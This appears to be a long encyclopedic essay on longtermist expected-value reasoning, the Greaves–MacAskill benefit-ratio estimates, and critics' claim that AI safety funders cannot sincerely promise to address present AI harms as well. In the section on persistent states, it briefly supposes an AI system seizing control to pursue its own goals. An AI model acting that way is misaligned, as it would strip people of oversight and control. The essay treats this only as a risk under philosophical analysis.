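# Longtermist expected value and the promise to fund work on both present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

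## Longtermist funders and the promise to address both kinds of AI harm

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It has influenced some of the largest private funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. People in that field, including funders, have also said that the harms AI systems cause today deserve attention and money. Critics doubt that anyone can sincerely hold both positions. The far future may hold vastly more people than are alive now, and the critics argue that a funder who multiplies probabilities by numbers that large must treat the harm to someone refused a job or a loan by a faulty algorithm as negligible. The strength of that argument depends on how the funder calculates and what exactly it promised.

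### Expected value and longtermism

The calculation in dispute is one of expected value. A donor takes each possible outcome of a choice, multiplies its value by its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose the same sum could pay for either of two projects:

- Project A saves 10 lives for certain: 1 × 10 = 10 lives.
- Project B has a 1% chance of saving 5,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody: 0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 50 lives.

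Project B has five times the expected value, although it fails 99 times in 100. A donor who considers only expected value is risk neutral. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, defended risk neutrality for charity, arguing that an investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but a grant that does no good carries no special penalty. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

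Longtermists consider many more outcomes. Familiar advice to governments about climate change or poverty covers decades or perhaps a century. Longtermists, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe them in *Essays on Longtermism*, ask whether the right choice today depends on effects thousands or even millions of years from now. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* breaks the view into three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better or worse. Without the last premise, which is a claim about cause and effect, the size of the future would give a donor no reason to do anything in particular.

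Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. A funder who holds the weaker view can treat the far future as one priority among several, but the critics' argument relies on the strong view or something close to it. According to *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023), the usual case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks to the far future and a small set of choice situations. The standard example of such a situation is a philanthropist deciding how to use uncommitted money, which is one reason the dispute has focused on funders.

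### Existential risk and the harms AI already causes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Open Philanthropy's staff treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of events that endanger billions of people. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent global totalitarian regime might be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived it. The difference matters when calculating expected value because only an existential catastrophe takes away the whole future that longtermists count.

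Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and it falls on both sides of that line. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) summarises the central worry as an AI system capable enough to rival humanity for control, with goals that clash with human values. Present AI harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labour abuse. Researchers who study them often call their field AI ethics, and Häggström adds deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use to its concerns.

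Writers on both sides used to call the two subjects "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström thinks people should drop those words. As late as 2021, estimates of when AI would reach a critical level of capability tended to run to decades, but by mid-2024 many had shrunk to single-digit years. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that "near-term" misdescribes bias and inequality, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and can belittle the people who work on them. The two subjects differ in the kind and scale of the harm, and their dates may well overlap. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the picture of two opposed camps is partly a caricature, since researchers in both support many of the same regulations.

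### The funders

Coefficient Giving is the main funder in this debate. It began as a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, became Open Philanthropy, and took its present name in November 2025. Its staff choose causes, look for grants within them and advise donors on where to give. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists more than a dozen causes, including malaria, lead poisoning, housing, farm animals, biosecurity and AI. The organisation selects causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness (how few resources a problem already receives).

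Most of the money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. The couple work closely with Coefficient Giving instead. Their early interest in AI grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to help others. Tuna told Forbes India in *Change agents* that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

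Coefficient Giving as a whole does not present itself as longtermist, though a large part of it once did. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it had a "longtermist" team and a "near-termist" one. It renamed the second "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because "near-termism" wrongly suggested that the team did not value future generations. It later renamed the "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because, its staff say in the glossary, these risks could also threaten many lives in the near future. Other organisations made the same change. The forum post *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* guesses that worries about public relations drove almost all of the shift, though it is "pretty uncertain". The guess and the official reason could both be right.

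Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* explains that staff judge a catastrophic-risk grant roughly by how much it lowers the chance of an event that endangers billions of people, and a health grant by how much it improves health or wellbeing worldwide. Where nobody can measure the result, as with the risk of bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving's staff rely more on qualitative comparison and ranking than on a formal estimate for each grant. The calculation that critics describe is therefore at most a background reason for choosing a cause, and staff do not appear to run it for each grant.

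Several smaller funders also matter. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, alongside Moskovitz as a donor to research on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Tallinn gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose stated aim of improving humanity's long-term prospects is effectively longtermist, though not labeled as such. The fund asks outside "recommenders" to judge applications. One of them, the blogger thezvi (2025), writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that time was so short that relying substantially on rules of thumb was inevitable. The Emerging Challenges Fund, which pools money from many donors, was originally called the Longtermism Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which both campaigns and makes grants, describes its mission as steering powerful technologies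 away from extreme large-scale risks, which doesn't commit it to any particular view about the far future.

### What an "address both" pledge can mean

An "address both" pledge is a statement by a funder or advocate that present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk both deserve resources. A well-known example from spring 2023 followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months. Critics complained that the letter overlooked the harms AI was already causing. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning" and added: "These are not mutually exclusive challenges."

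The second came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The group's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the "negative impacts of AI that are already being felt across the world". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that prioritising present harms exclusively would be reckless and that "it would also be reckless to ignore them", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. In remarks that Häggström quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, called replacement by a smarter digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, which he said "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

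Nobody in these examples promised a sum of money. Their words leave room for three quite different commitments.

The weakest is the claim that talking about catastrophic risk does not crowd out talk of present harms. Häggström considers two neighbouring fields that draw on a common pool of attention. Suppose AI safety receives 40 units of attention and AI ethics 60. If the pool stays at 100 and safety rises to 60, ethics falls to 40. If the excitement enlarges the pool to 130, safety can rise to 60 and ethics to 70. Which happens is an empirical question, and the evidence is thin. Häggström cites a review by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in the months after the 2023 letters, and an experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with ethics problems. Häggström, whose sympathies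 lie mostly with AI safety, grants that neither study settles the question. Both studies also concern the public at large, and a foundation with a fixed grant budget could still have to take money from ethics to give more to safety.

A stronger reading is that society as a whole, including governments, companies and all foundations, should pay for both. Someone can believe this and still give every dollar to one side, just as a cancer charity can support public spending on heart disease. The Center for AI Safety's talk of a global priority fits this reading best, as does much of what the Future of Life Institute wrote, since its staff cited their support for the EU AI Act and for action by American regulators against misleading AI claims. People who agree that society should pay for both can still disagree about whether it divides the money fairly. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint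 in AI ethics that existential risk draws funding away from pressing social harms, and note that some people on the safety side dispute the imbalance.

The most demanding reading of the promise is that this funder will pay for both out of its own budget, where a dollar for one purpose is a dollar less for the other. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger acknowledges that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Coefficient Giving does fund near-term causes as well as work on catastrophic risk, and it has pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). But the promise concerns present AI harms, and malaria nets do nothing for a worker whom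 hiring software screens out. The "vast majority" of the work that Coefficient Giving funds through its AI programme is aimed at catastrophic risk, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025). A funder could thus show that large expected values don't crowd out every near-term cause and still give little to present AI harms.

### The collapse argument

The collapse argument below is one version of the critics' case. It includes every step needed to support the charge of insincerity. It uses the benefit ratio, which is the best attainable far-future benefit per dollar divided by the best attainable near-future benefit per dollar. At a ratio of 1,000, a dollar for the far future does as much expected good as $1,000 spent on people alive today.

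1. The funder supports work on catastrophic AI risk because of longtermism, and so values its grants by their expected effect on everyone who may ever live.
2. Valued in this way, the benefit ratio is astronomically large, and it stays so however much the funder has already spent on catastrophic risk.
3. The funder sends each dollar wherever this expected value is highest.
4. An "address both" pledge promises present AI harms more than a token share of the funder's own money, and a funder who knows that its method rules this out cannot make the promise sincerely.

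Conclusion: present AI harms will get almost nothing from the funder, and its "address both" pledge cannot be sincere.

Premises 1 to 3 imply the prediction about money, and premise 4 turns that prediction into a charge against the funder's honesty. Funders have described reasoning close to premise 3. Berger describes a practice of moving money towards the area with higher returns until an extra dollar does about equal good everywhere. Under premise 2, a funder never reaches that point. If the ratio of far-future to present returns starts at 1,000,000 and heavy spending halves the far-future return ten times, the ratio is still about 977, so the next dollar also goes to the far future. Uncertainty about longtermism does not obviously change this. Karnofsky, setting out the case against spreading money around, observed that if one set of beliefs seems to make giving 10,000 times better, even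 a 1% chance that those beliefs are right leaves it far ahead (0.01 × 10,000 = 100).

Those who defend work on catastrophic AI risk by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning reject premise 1. They hold that the danger to people now alive justifies the spending, with no appeal to the far future. The reply from neglectedness and diminishing returns is that each further dollar spent on the same problem does less good. This is an objection to premise 2, in particular to its claim that the ratio stays astronomical as spending grows.

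There are two ways to reject premise 3. The first is to argue from moral uncertainty, that a funder who is unsure which moral theory is right, and not just unsure about facts, need not let the longtermist total decide every dollar. People who argue this often also reject fanaticism, the policy of letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any sure, ordinary good. The second is worldview diversification, Karnofsky's own answer to the case he had set out. A funder who follows it divides the budget between several sets of moral and factual beliefs and spends each share by the standards of that set, so no single total determines the whole budget.

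Premise 4 fails for any funder who meant only that discussing one kind of AI harm does not prevent discussion of the other, or that society should pay for work on both. Such a funder may spend nothing on present AI harms and still have told the truth.

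## How the calculation makes near-term benefits look small

The collapse argument depends on an astronomically large benefit ratio. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning behind such ratios in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He argued that so many people could live if civilisation settled the stars that total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, should make raising the chance of that settlement their top priority.

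Ten years later Bostrom did the sum for existential risk, in a passage that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in a 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, quote. He took 10¹⁶ future lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros), the most conservative of his estimates, and supposed that someone lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

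He added that one might argue that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. That doesn't follow if the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, because matching a billion lives would take a reduction of one in ten million. The claim depends on a larger future, such as one with 10²⁴ lives, where a reduction of one in a quadrillion would be enough.

Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, also from 2013, reached a similar conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions. Beckstead argued that what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions, billions and trillions of years. This includes preventing permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

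Neither Bostrom's sum nor Beckstead's thesis includes a cost estimate. A funder with a fixed budget needs to know how much a dollar lowers the risk and what else that dollar could buy. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates both. The essay became a chapter of the 2025 Oxford collection that Greaves and colleagues edited.

### The benefit ratio and the thesis it supports

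Greaves and MacAskill call their main claim axiological strong longtermism. "Axiological" means that it concerns how good an option is, and leaves open whether anyone has a duty to choose it. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today:

- every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future;
- every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

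The calculation treats the near future as roughly the next 100 years. It measures expected benefits against a baseline in which the money is wasted. It covers decisions by a society or an individual donor free to spend money on any cause, and by a person choosing a career.

They derive the thesis from the benefit ratio. Suppose the best far-future project is worth 1,000 units and does no net harm in the near term, while the best near-future project is worth 100 units, so the ratio is 10. The best option overall must be worth at least 1,000 units, so any option within 10% of it is worth at least 900. At most 100 of those units can come from the near term, so at least 800 must come from the far future, which is eight times the near-term maximum. In general, if the ratio is *n* and "near-best" means within a fraction *ε* of the best, a near-best option does at least (1 − *ε*)*n* − 1 times as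 much good in the far future as in the near future. For a ratio of 4,000 and a margin of 10%, this is 3,599.

The thesis by itself doesn't imply that near-term spending should be zero. If returns are constant, a foundation that gives 90% of its budget to the best far-future cause and 10% to malaria nets still achieves 90% of the best possible result, so its budget counts as near-best. The collapse argument reaches zero by also assuming that the funder sends every dollar wherever expected value is highest.

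Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the thesis creates an obligation. They think one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. Their clearest case is a donor deciding where to send money already set aside for charity, since switching requires little sacrifice. They support the principle with examples such as voting or cutting one's carbon emissions, where people may still have a duty to act even though each person's action makes a tiny difference to any one individual. Prompted by a referee, they concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, whereas choosing the far future over the present may.

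### From the size of the future to a figure for AI

The ratio depends first on how many people will live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest figure, the restricted estimate, assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, similar to other mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century. That makes 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, future people. The estimate excludes space settlement and conscious computers.

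Including space settlement and digital minds increases the total enormously. Greaves and MacAskill use figures from the researcher Toby Newberry, who estimates that a civilisation spread through the Solar System would contain 10²⁷ lives, and one of digital minds across the Milky Way 10⁴⁵. An average over such possibilities depends almost entirely on the largest of them. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, while a 50% chance that humanity has no future only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as a floor for any reasonable view. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of anything bigger.

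Multiplying by the whole future only makes sense if something done this century can affect all of it. The effects of most decisions may fade or become impossible to predict, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this happens for some decisions. They respond by looking for persistent states, such as extinction, which tend to last once the world has entered them. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there.

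Advanced AI might create others. In one scenario, an AI system far more capable than people takes control to pursue its own goals. In another, an authoritarian government gets such a system first, uses it to crush all opposition, and eventually hands power to a successor AI that shares its ideology. Software can be copied indefinitely, so either regime might last as long as civilisation does. The population could be huge in both cases, and the loss would be how badly those lives went. "Lives saved" in the AI estimate is therefore shorthand for a benefit as valuable as saving that many lives.

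The estimate itself takes four steps:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century is 0.1%.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would avert 1% of those catastrophes. The absolute reduction in risk is 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.
3. A $100 donation is one ten-millionth of $1 billion. If its effect is proportional, it lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²).
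4. Multiplying by 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁴ expected lives gives one trillion, one million or 100 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their near-term comparison. By GiveWell's figures, nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Dividing each AI figure by 0.025 gives benefit ratios of 4 × 10¹³, 4 × 10⁷ and 4,000. Even at the smallest ratio, a dollar spent on AI safety would do as much good as $4,000 spent on nets.

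### Asteroids and pandemics

Greaves and MacAskill did the same calculation for two other risks. For asteroids, they started with NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which by 2012 had spent $71 million tracking objects that might hit the Earth. They assumed that an impact by an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. The risk of such an impact from undiscovered asteroids is about 1 in 150 million over the next century, and finding them would cost at most another $1.2 billion. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, the search would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion.

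For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill drew on Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose three methods put the risk of an extinction-level outbreak this century at between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill averaged the two methods that gave lower results and got 1 in 22,000. If $250 billion spent on health systems cut that risk by 1%, the absolute reduction would be about 1 in 2.2 million. They consider this estimate very conservative, partly because general spending on health systems isn't aimed specifically at preventing extinction.

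| Lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Past asteroid survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

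With 10²⁴ or 10¹⁸ future lives, every far-future project that Greaves and MacAskill evaluate does more good than bednets. With the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, pandemic spending does slightly less good than bednets, and further asteroid detection does about 1/800 as much. The past asteroid survey does twice as much good as bednets, but nobody can fund it again. Greaves and MacAskill maintain that the benefit ratio is large even on the restricted estimate, but of the projects they evaluate, only AI supports that claim.

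Their estimates for AI also rest on the least evidence. They write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of what AI safety work achieves per dollar.

Estimates vary widely even for asteroids, which are among the easier risks to quantify. In the plain-language version of the argument, Greaves and colleagues cite an older estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. With 10¹⁴ future people, that saves 50 million lives in expectation at $400 each, or 0.25 lives per $100. This is ten times the bednet figure and more than 8,000 times the result for further detection in the working paper, which was published the same year and shares two authors with the plain-language version. One project deflects asteroids and the other looks for them, but most of the gap comes from the assumed risk.

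### Which inputs carry the result

The 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe has some outside support. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from human-level AI was 5%, and an earlier poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks with the same median. They say that expert opinion tends to fall between 1% and 10%, so their figure is a tenth of the low end. Surveys are weak evidence about an event with no precedent, but they have at least discounted them heavily.

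Greaves and MacAskill cite no survey or trial for the claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes; it is their own judgement. In their 2019 draft, they asked readers to suppose that $1 billion would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%. They used 10¹⁵ future lives, which made a $10,000 gift worth 100,000 lives. They assume the same 0.001% in the plain-language version, and in the 2021 working paper they reach it by multiplying 0.1% by 1%. Splitting the number into two parts makes it easier to examine but adds no evidence about what AI safety grants accomplish.

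Whether doubts about AI safety spending change the ranking depends on the estimated number of future lives. Suppose a sceptic thinks that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by only one in a quadrillion, ten billion times less than Greaves and MacAskill assume. With 10²⁴ future lives, their main estimate, $100 still does as much good as saving 100 people, which is 4,000 times as much as it would do if spent on bednets. Almost any non-zero view of what AI safety work achieves gives the same ranking on that estimate. With 10¹⁴ lives, a sceptic can accept the 0.1% risk and still rank bednets higher by believing that $1 billion removes less than 1/400,000 of that risk.

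Greaves and MacAskill discuss a more pessimistic case in which the future holds 10¹⁴ people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety spending then saves 0.001 lives per $100, one twenty-fifth as many as spending on bed nets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but they grant that the matter is contentious and have some sympathy with the complaint that such numbers are arbitrary. They list the cost-effectiveness figures among the three weakest points of their case. The other two are how to act when we may have no clue about long-run effects, and whether it is fanatical to rely on expected value when the probabilities are so small.

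The result also depends on giving a benefit the same weight whenever it happens. Greaves and MacAskill make this assumption, and they say even a modest discount for lateness itself would make the argument fail. At 1% a year, with a constant population lasting forever, everything after the first century adds up to about 37% of the total value. (The 2019 draft uses the same example but puts the later value at a third of the first century's, when it should be nearly 60%.) Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of the specialists favoured a rate at or near zero.

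The asteroid and pandemic figures also depend on a less obvious assumption, that it is good for future people to come into existence. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who are never born may see little loss in extinction beyond the deaths it involves, and on that view the figures would be far smaller. The AI figure depends less on this assumption, because if a vast population will exist under either a good regime or a bad one, improving their lives counts as a benefit on most moral views.

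Uncertainty about all these inputs helps the case for near-term causes less than it may seem to. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no known project for the far future does more good than bednets, a funder could pay for research to find one that does, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. To rebut this, a critic would have to show that no useful projects exist now and that almost certainly none ever will.

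Other disputes concern the method more broadly. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, from the Oxford collection, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that it is not in standard population models. Greaves and MacAskill say that their own argument depends on how little the world now spends on the far future.

### The first hundred years, or the first thousand

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Short-run effects would be "little more than tie-breakers".

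The calculation assumes a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years at a constant population, which gives an expected 10 million years, or 100,000 centuries. A project whose benefits last as long as civilisation does would then match the expected value of one that helps only people alive in the next century, even if its benefit per century were only 1/100,000 as large.

Critics focused on the line. The blog post *against longtermism* (2020) describes strong longtermism as a philosophy on which one should "simply ignore the consequences" of an action over the first 100 to 1,000 years. This description omits the original qualifiers "in the first instance" and "often", as well as the role of near-term effects as tie-breakers. The omission matters less to a funder than it might seem, because two options are not tied when their far-future effects differ by a factor of thousands or trillions.

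By 2021 the wording had softened. The paper no longer mentioned tie-breakers or suggested ignoring a thousand years, and its thesis covered "the most important decision situations" rather than "a wide class" of them. Greaves and MacAskill also denied that near-future benefits are small in any absolute sense, saying only that the available far-future benefits are many times larger. But they still held that, where the thesis applies, one can find the near-best options by looking in the first instance only at far-future effects. The thesis covers decisions about how to spend money across all causes, so the advice to a large foundation barely changed.

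### Present AI harms and the bednet figure

The calculation doesn't include present AI harms and uses malaria prevention with bednets to represent all near-term good. Greaves and MacAskill chose it because they wanted a rough upper limit, and few projects with rigorous evidence save lives so cheaply. If bednets are the limit, every other near-term project does at most as much good per dollar. A grant to audit hiring software therefore ranks below AI safety, even though no one has estimated what the audit would achieve.

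The limit might be wrong. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a more speculative project could do more near-term good than bednets, and they leave aside work to help farm animals. But only a very large error would reverse the comparison. On the restricted estimate, a project against present AI harms would need to do 4,000 times as much good as bednets to match work on catastrophic AI risk, the equivalent of saving a life for every dollar. On the main estimate, it would need to do 40 trillion times as much.

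For this part of the argument, Greaves and MacAskill also equate value with total wellbeing. If a biased system wrongly rejects a worker, the calculation counts the loss in that worker's wellbeing and any effects on other people, but not the unfairness itself. Someone who objects to discrimination mainly because it is unjust will think the calculation leaves out what matters most, even if its figures are accurate.

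The calculation also leaves out what near-term projects do for the far future. The bednet figure covers only near-term benefits, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that they haven't ruled out bednets also being the best way to improve the far future. They think this is unlikely, and cite a warning that such a convergence would be suspicious. The omission could matter more for present AI harms. Surveillance is already one of them, and in the scenario where an authoritarian regime entrenches itself, an AI police force stops rebellions before they start. Limits on AI surveillance today might make that outcome a little less likely. If so, a funder who relied on this calculation could have a strong reason to fund those limits, mainly because they might help prevent such a regime and hardly at all because of the people under surveillance now.

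## From the calculation to the charge of insincerity

A funder can accept Greaves and MacAskill's ranking and still care about the people whom AI systems harm today. A critic who calls the funder's "address both" pledge insincere has to show that nobody can both accept the ranking and mean the pledge. Several critics come close to saying this, for different reasons, but none sets out all four premises of the collapse argument.

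### What the critics wrote

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who used to be a longtermist, relies most heavily on the numbers. Torres's 2021 Current Affairs article, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, offers a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. That percentage comes to 10 billion people, so a longtermist who goes by the totals would choose to benefit them. The example assumes that each future person gains as much as someone escaping poverty, and with the same certainty. Torres concludes that, for longtermists, everything other than existential risk is "smaller fish not worth frying".

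Much of the essay's evidence comes from Bostrom, including his remark that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three, and four". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a forum post, points out that the essay omits the start of that sentence, where Bostrom limits the claim to standard utilitarians. The remark therefore doesn't commit a funder who isn't a utilitarian to Bostrom's priorities. HaydnBelfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thinks that newer versions of longtermism, including Greaves and MacAskill's, escape them. These versions may escape the complaints about tone and utilitarian assumptions, but they still contain the benefit ratio, which is the only part of them that the collapse argument requires.

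Torres came closer to the question of sincerity in a later interview, Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*. Torres grants that a number of longtermists give money to relieve poverty and care about shorter-term problems, but worries that their ideology implies the suffering of people alive today matters "only insofar as" dealing with it improves the very far future. Torres therefore thinks these donors are better than their theory, which is nearly the opposite of accusing them of insincerity.

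The published argument closest to the collapse argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other. They think this becomes impossible once longtermists treat existential risk as categorically more important. They write that the longtermist position "cannot recognize present harms as comparably important" without giving up its quantitative method. They blame expected value calculations that include endless future generations, and a style of cost-benefit analysis that excludes human rights.

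Two features of the position paper make the word "cannot" look better supported than it is. First, Loi and colleagues define longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. This is strong longtermism, and a funder can hold the weaker view without accepting it. Second, they describe the value of the future as "virtually infinite". If it were infinite, no finite benefit to living people could compete with it. But on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate, the value is very large but finite, and bednets do slightly better than spending on health systems to guard against pandemics.

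Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, does accuse people of bad faith. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the movement to build such systems harms marginalised groups and uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". This charge is about motives and intellectual history. A company could use talk of safety in this way without any view about how many people will live in the future, and a funder could follow the expected value calculation in good faith.

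In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls a conversation more than ten years earlier in which someone made the same calculation. They explained that even a minute chance of a superintelligent machine wiping out humanity outweighed everything else, because so many people would live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous. According to TIME's profile of her, she and Torres believe that such ideologies predispose their followers to tolerate almost any means, including widespread poverty, if the ends become slightly more likely. That is a much stronger claim than the collapse argument, which is only that a funder will leave present harms alone.

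David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, said on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that effective altruists had moved very large sums away from programmes that save a life for about $5,000 and towards AI safety. Since they say they care about what the next dollar achieves, he thinks they need very good reasons for taking it from work with such strong evidence behind it. He also complained that people worried about extinction have captured the term "AI safety", which makes it harder to fund work on other dangers, such as the militarisation of AI. These criticisms don't depend on anyone being insincere. Thorstad once worked for Greaves, and on the same podcast he called her "one of the absolute best philosophers alive".

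The collapse argument is therefore a reconstruction. Torres and AlgorithmWatch together provide the first two premises, and Thorstad's remarks about the next dollar are close to the third. Gebru and Torres allege bad faith, but on other grounds. None of the four argues that a funder's arithmetic proves its pledge is a lie.

### The Distraction Argument

People who defend work on catastrophic AI risk usually answer a different complaint, that talking about extinction distracts everyone from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument. They assembled it from press articles and blog posts, including one by Thorstad, and gave it two premises:

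1. Talk of existential AI risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the alarm. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but executives have long been prominent in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies used their position to play down risks. As for politicians,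 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, while President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

The political examples have dated. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Newsom signed a law on catastrophic AI risk that September. The point about causes holds up better, since critics have mostly shown that fear of extinction and neglect of present harms exist side by side. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument "largely unsupported", though they concede that some distraction is possible. (Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter drew this very complaint.)

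Even if Swoboda and colleagues are entirely right about the Distraction Argument, the collapse argument could still hold. The Distraction Argument concerns public discussion, where attention to one danger can increase attention to another. The collapse argument concerns the rule one funder uses to divide its budget. If newspapers covered both subjects and legislators passed laws on both, a foundation that gave every dollar to the cause with the highest expected value would still give nothing to the other. Swoboda and colleagues address this only in passing. They allow that some people may think only far-future existential risks matter, and reply that many advocates consider both present and future risks, but this doesn't answer the collapse argument, which disputes whether those advocates can be sincere.

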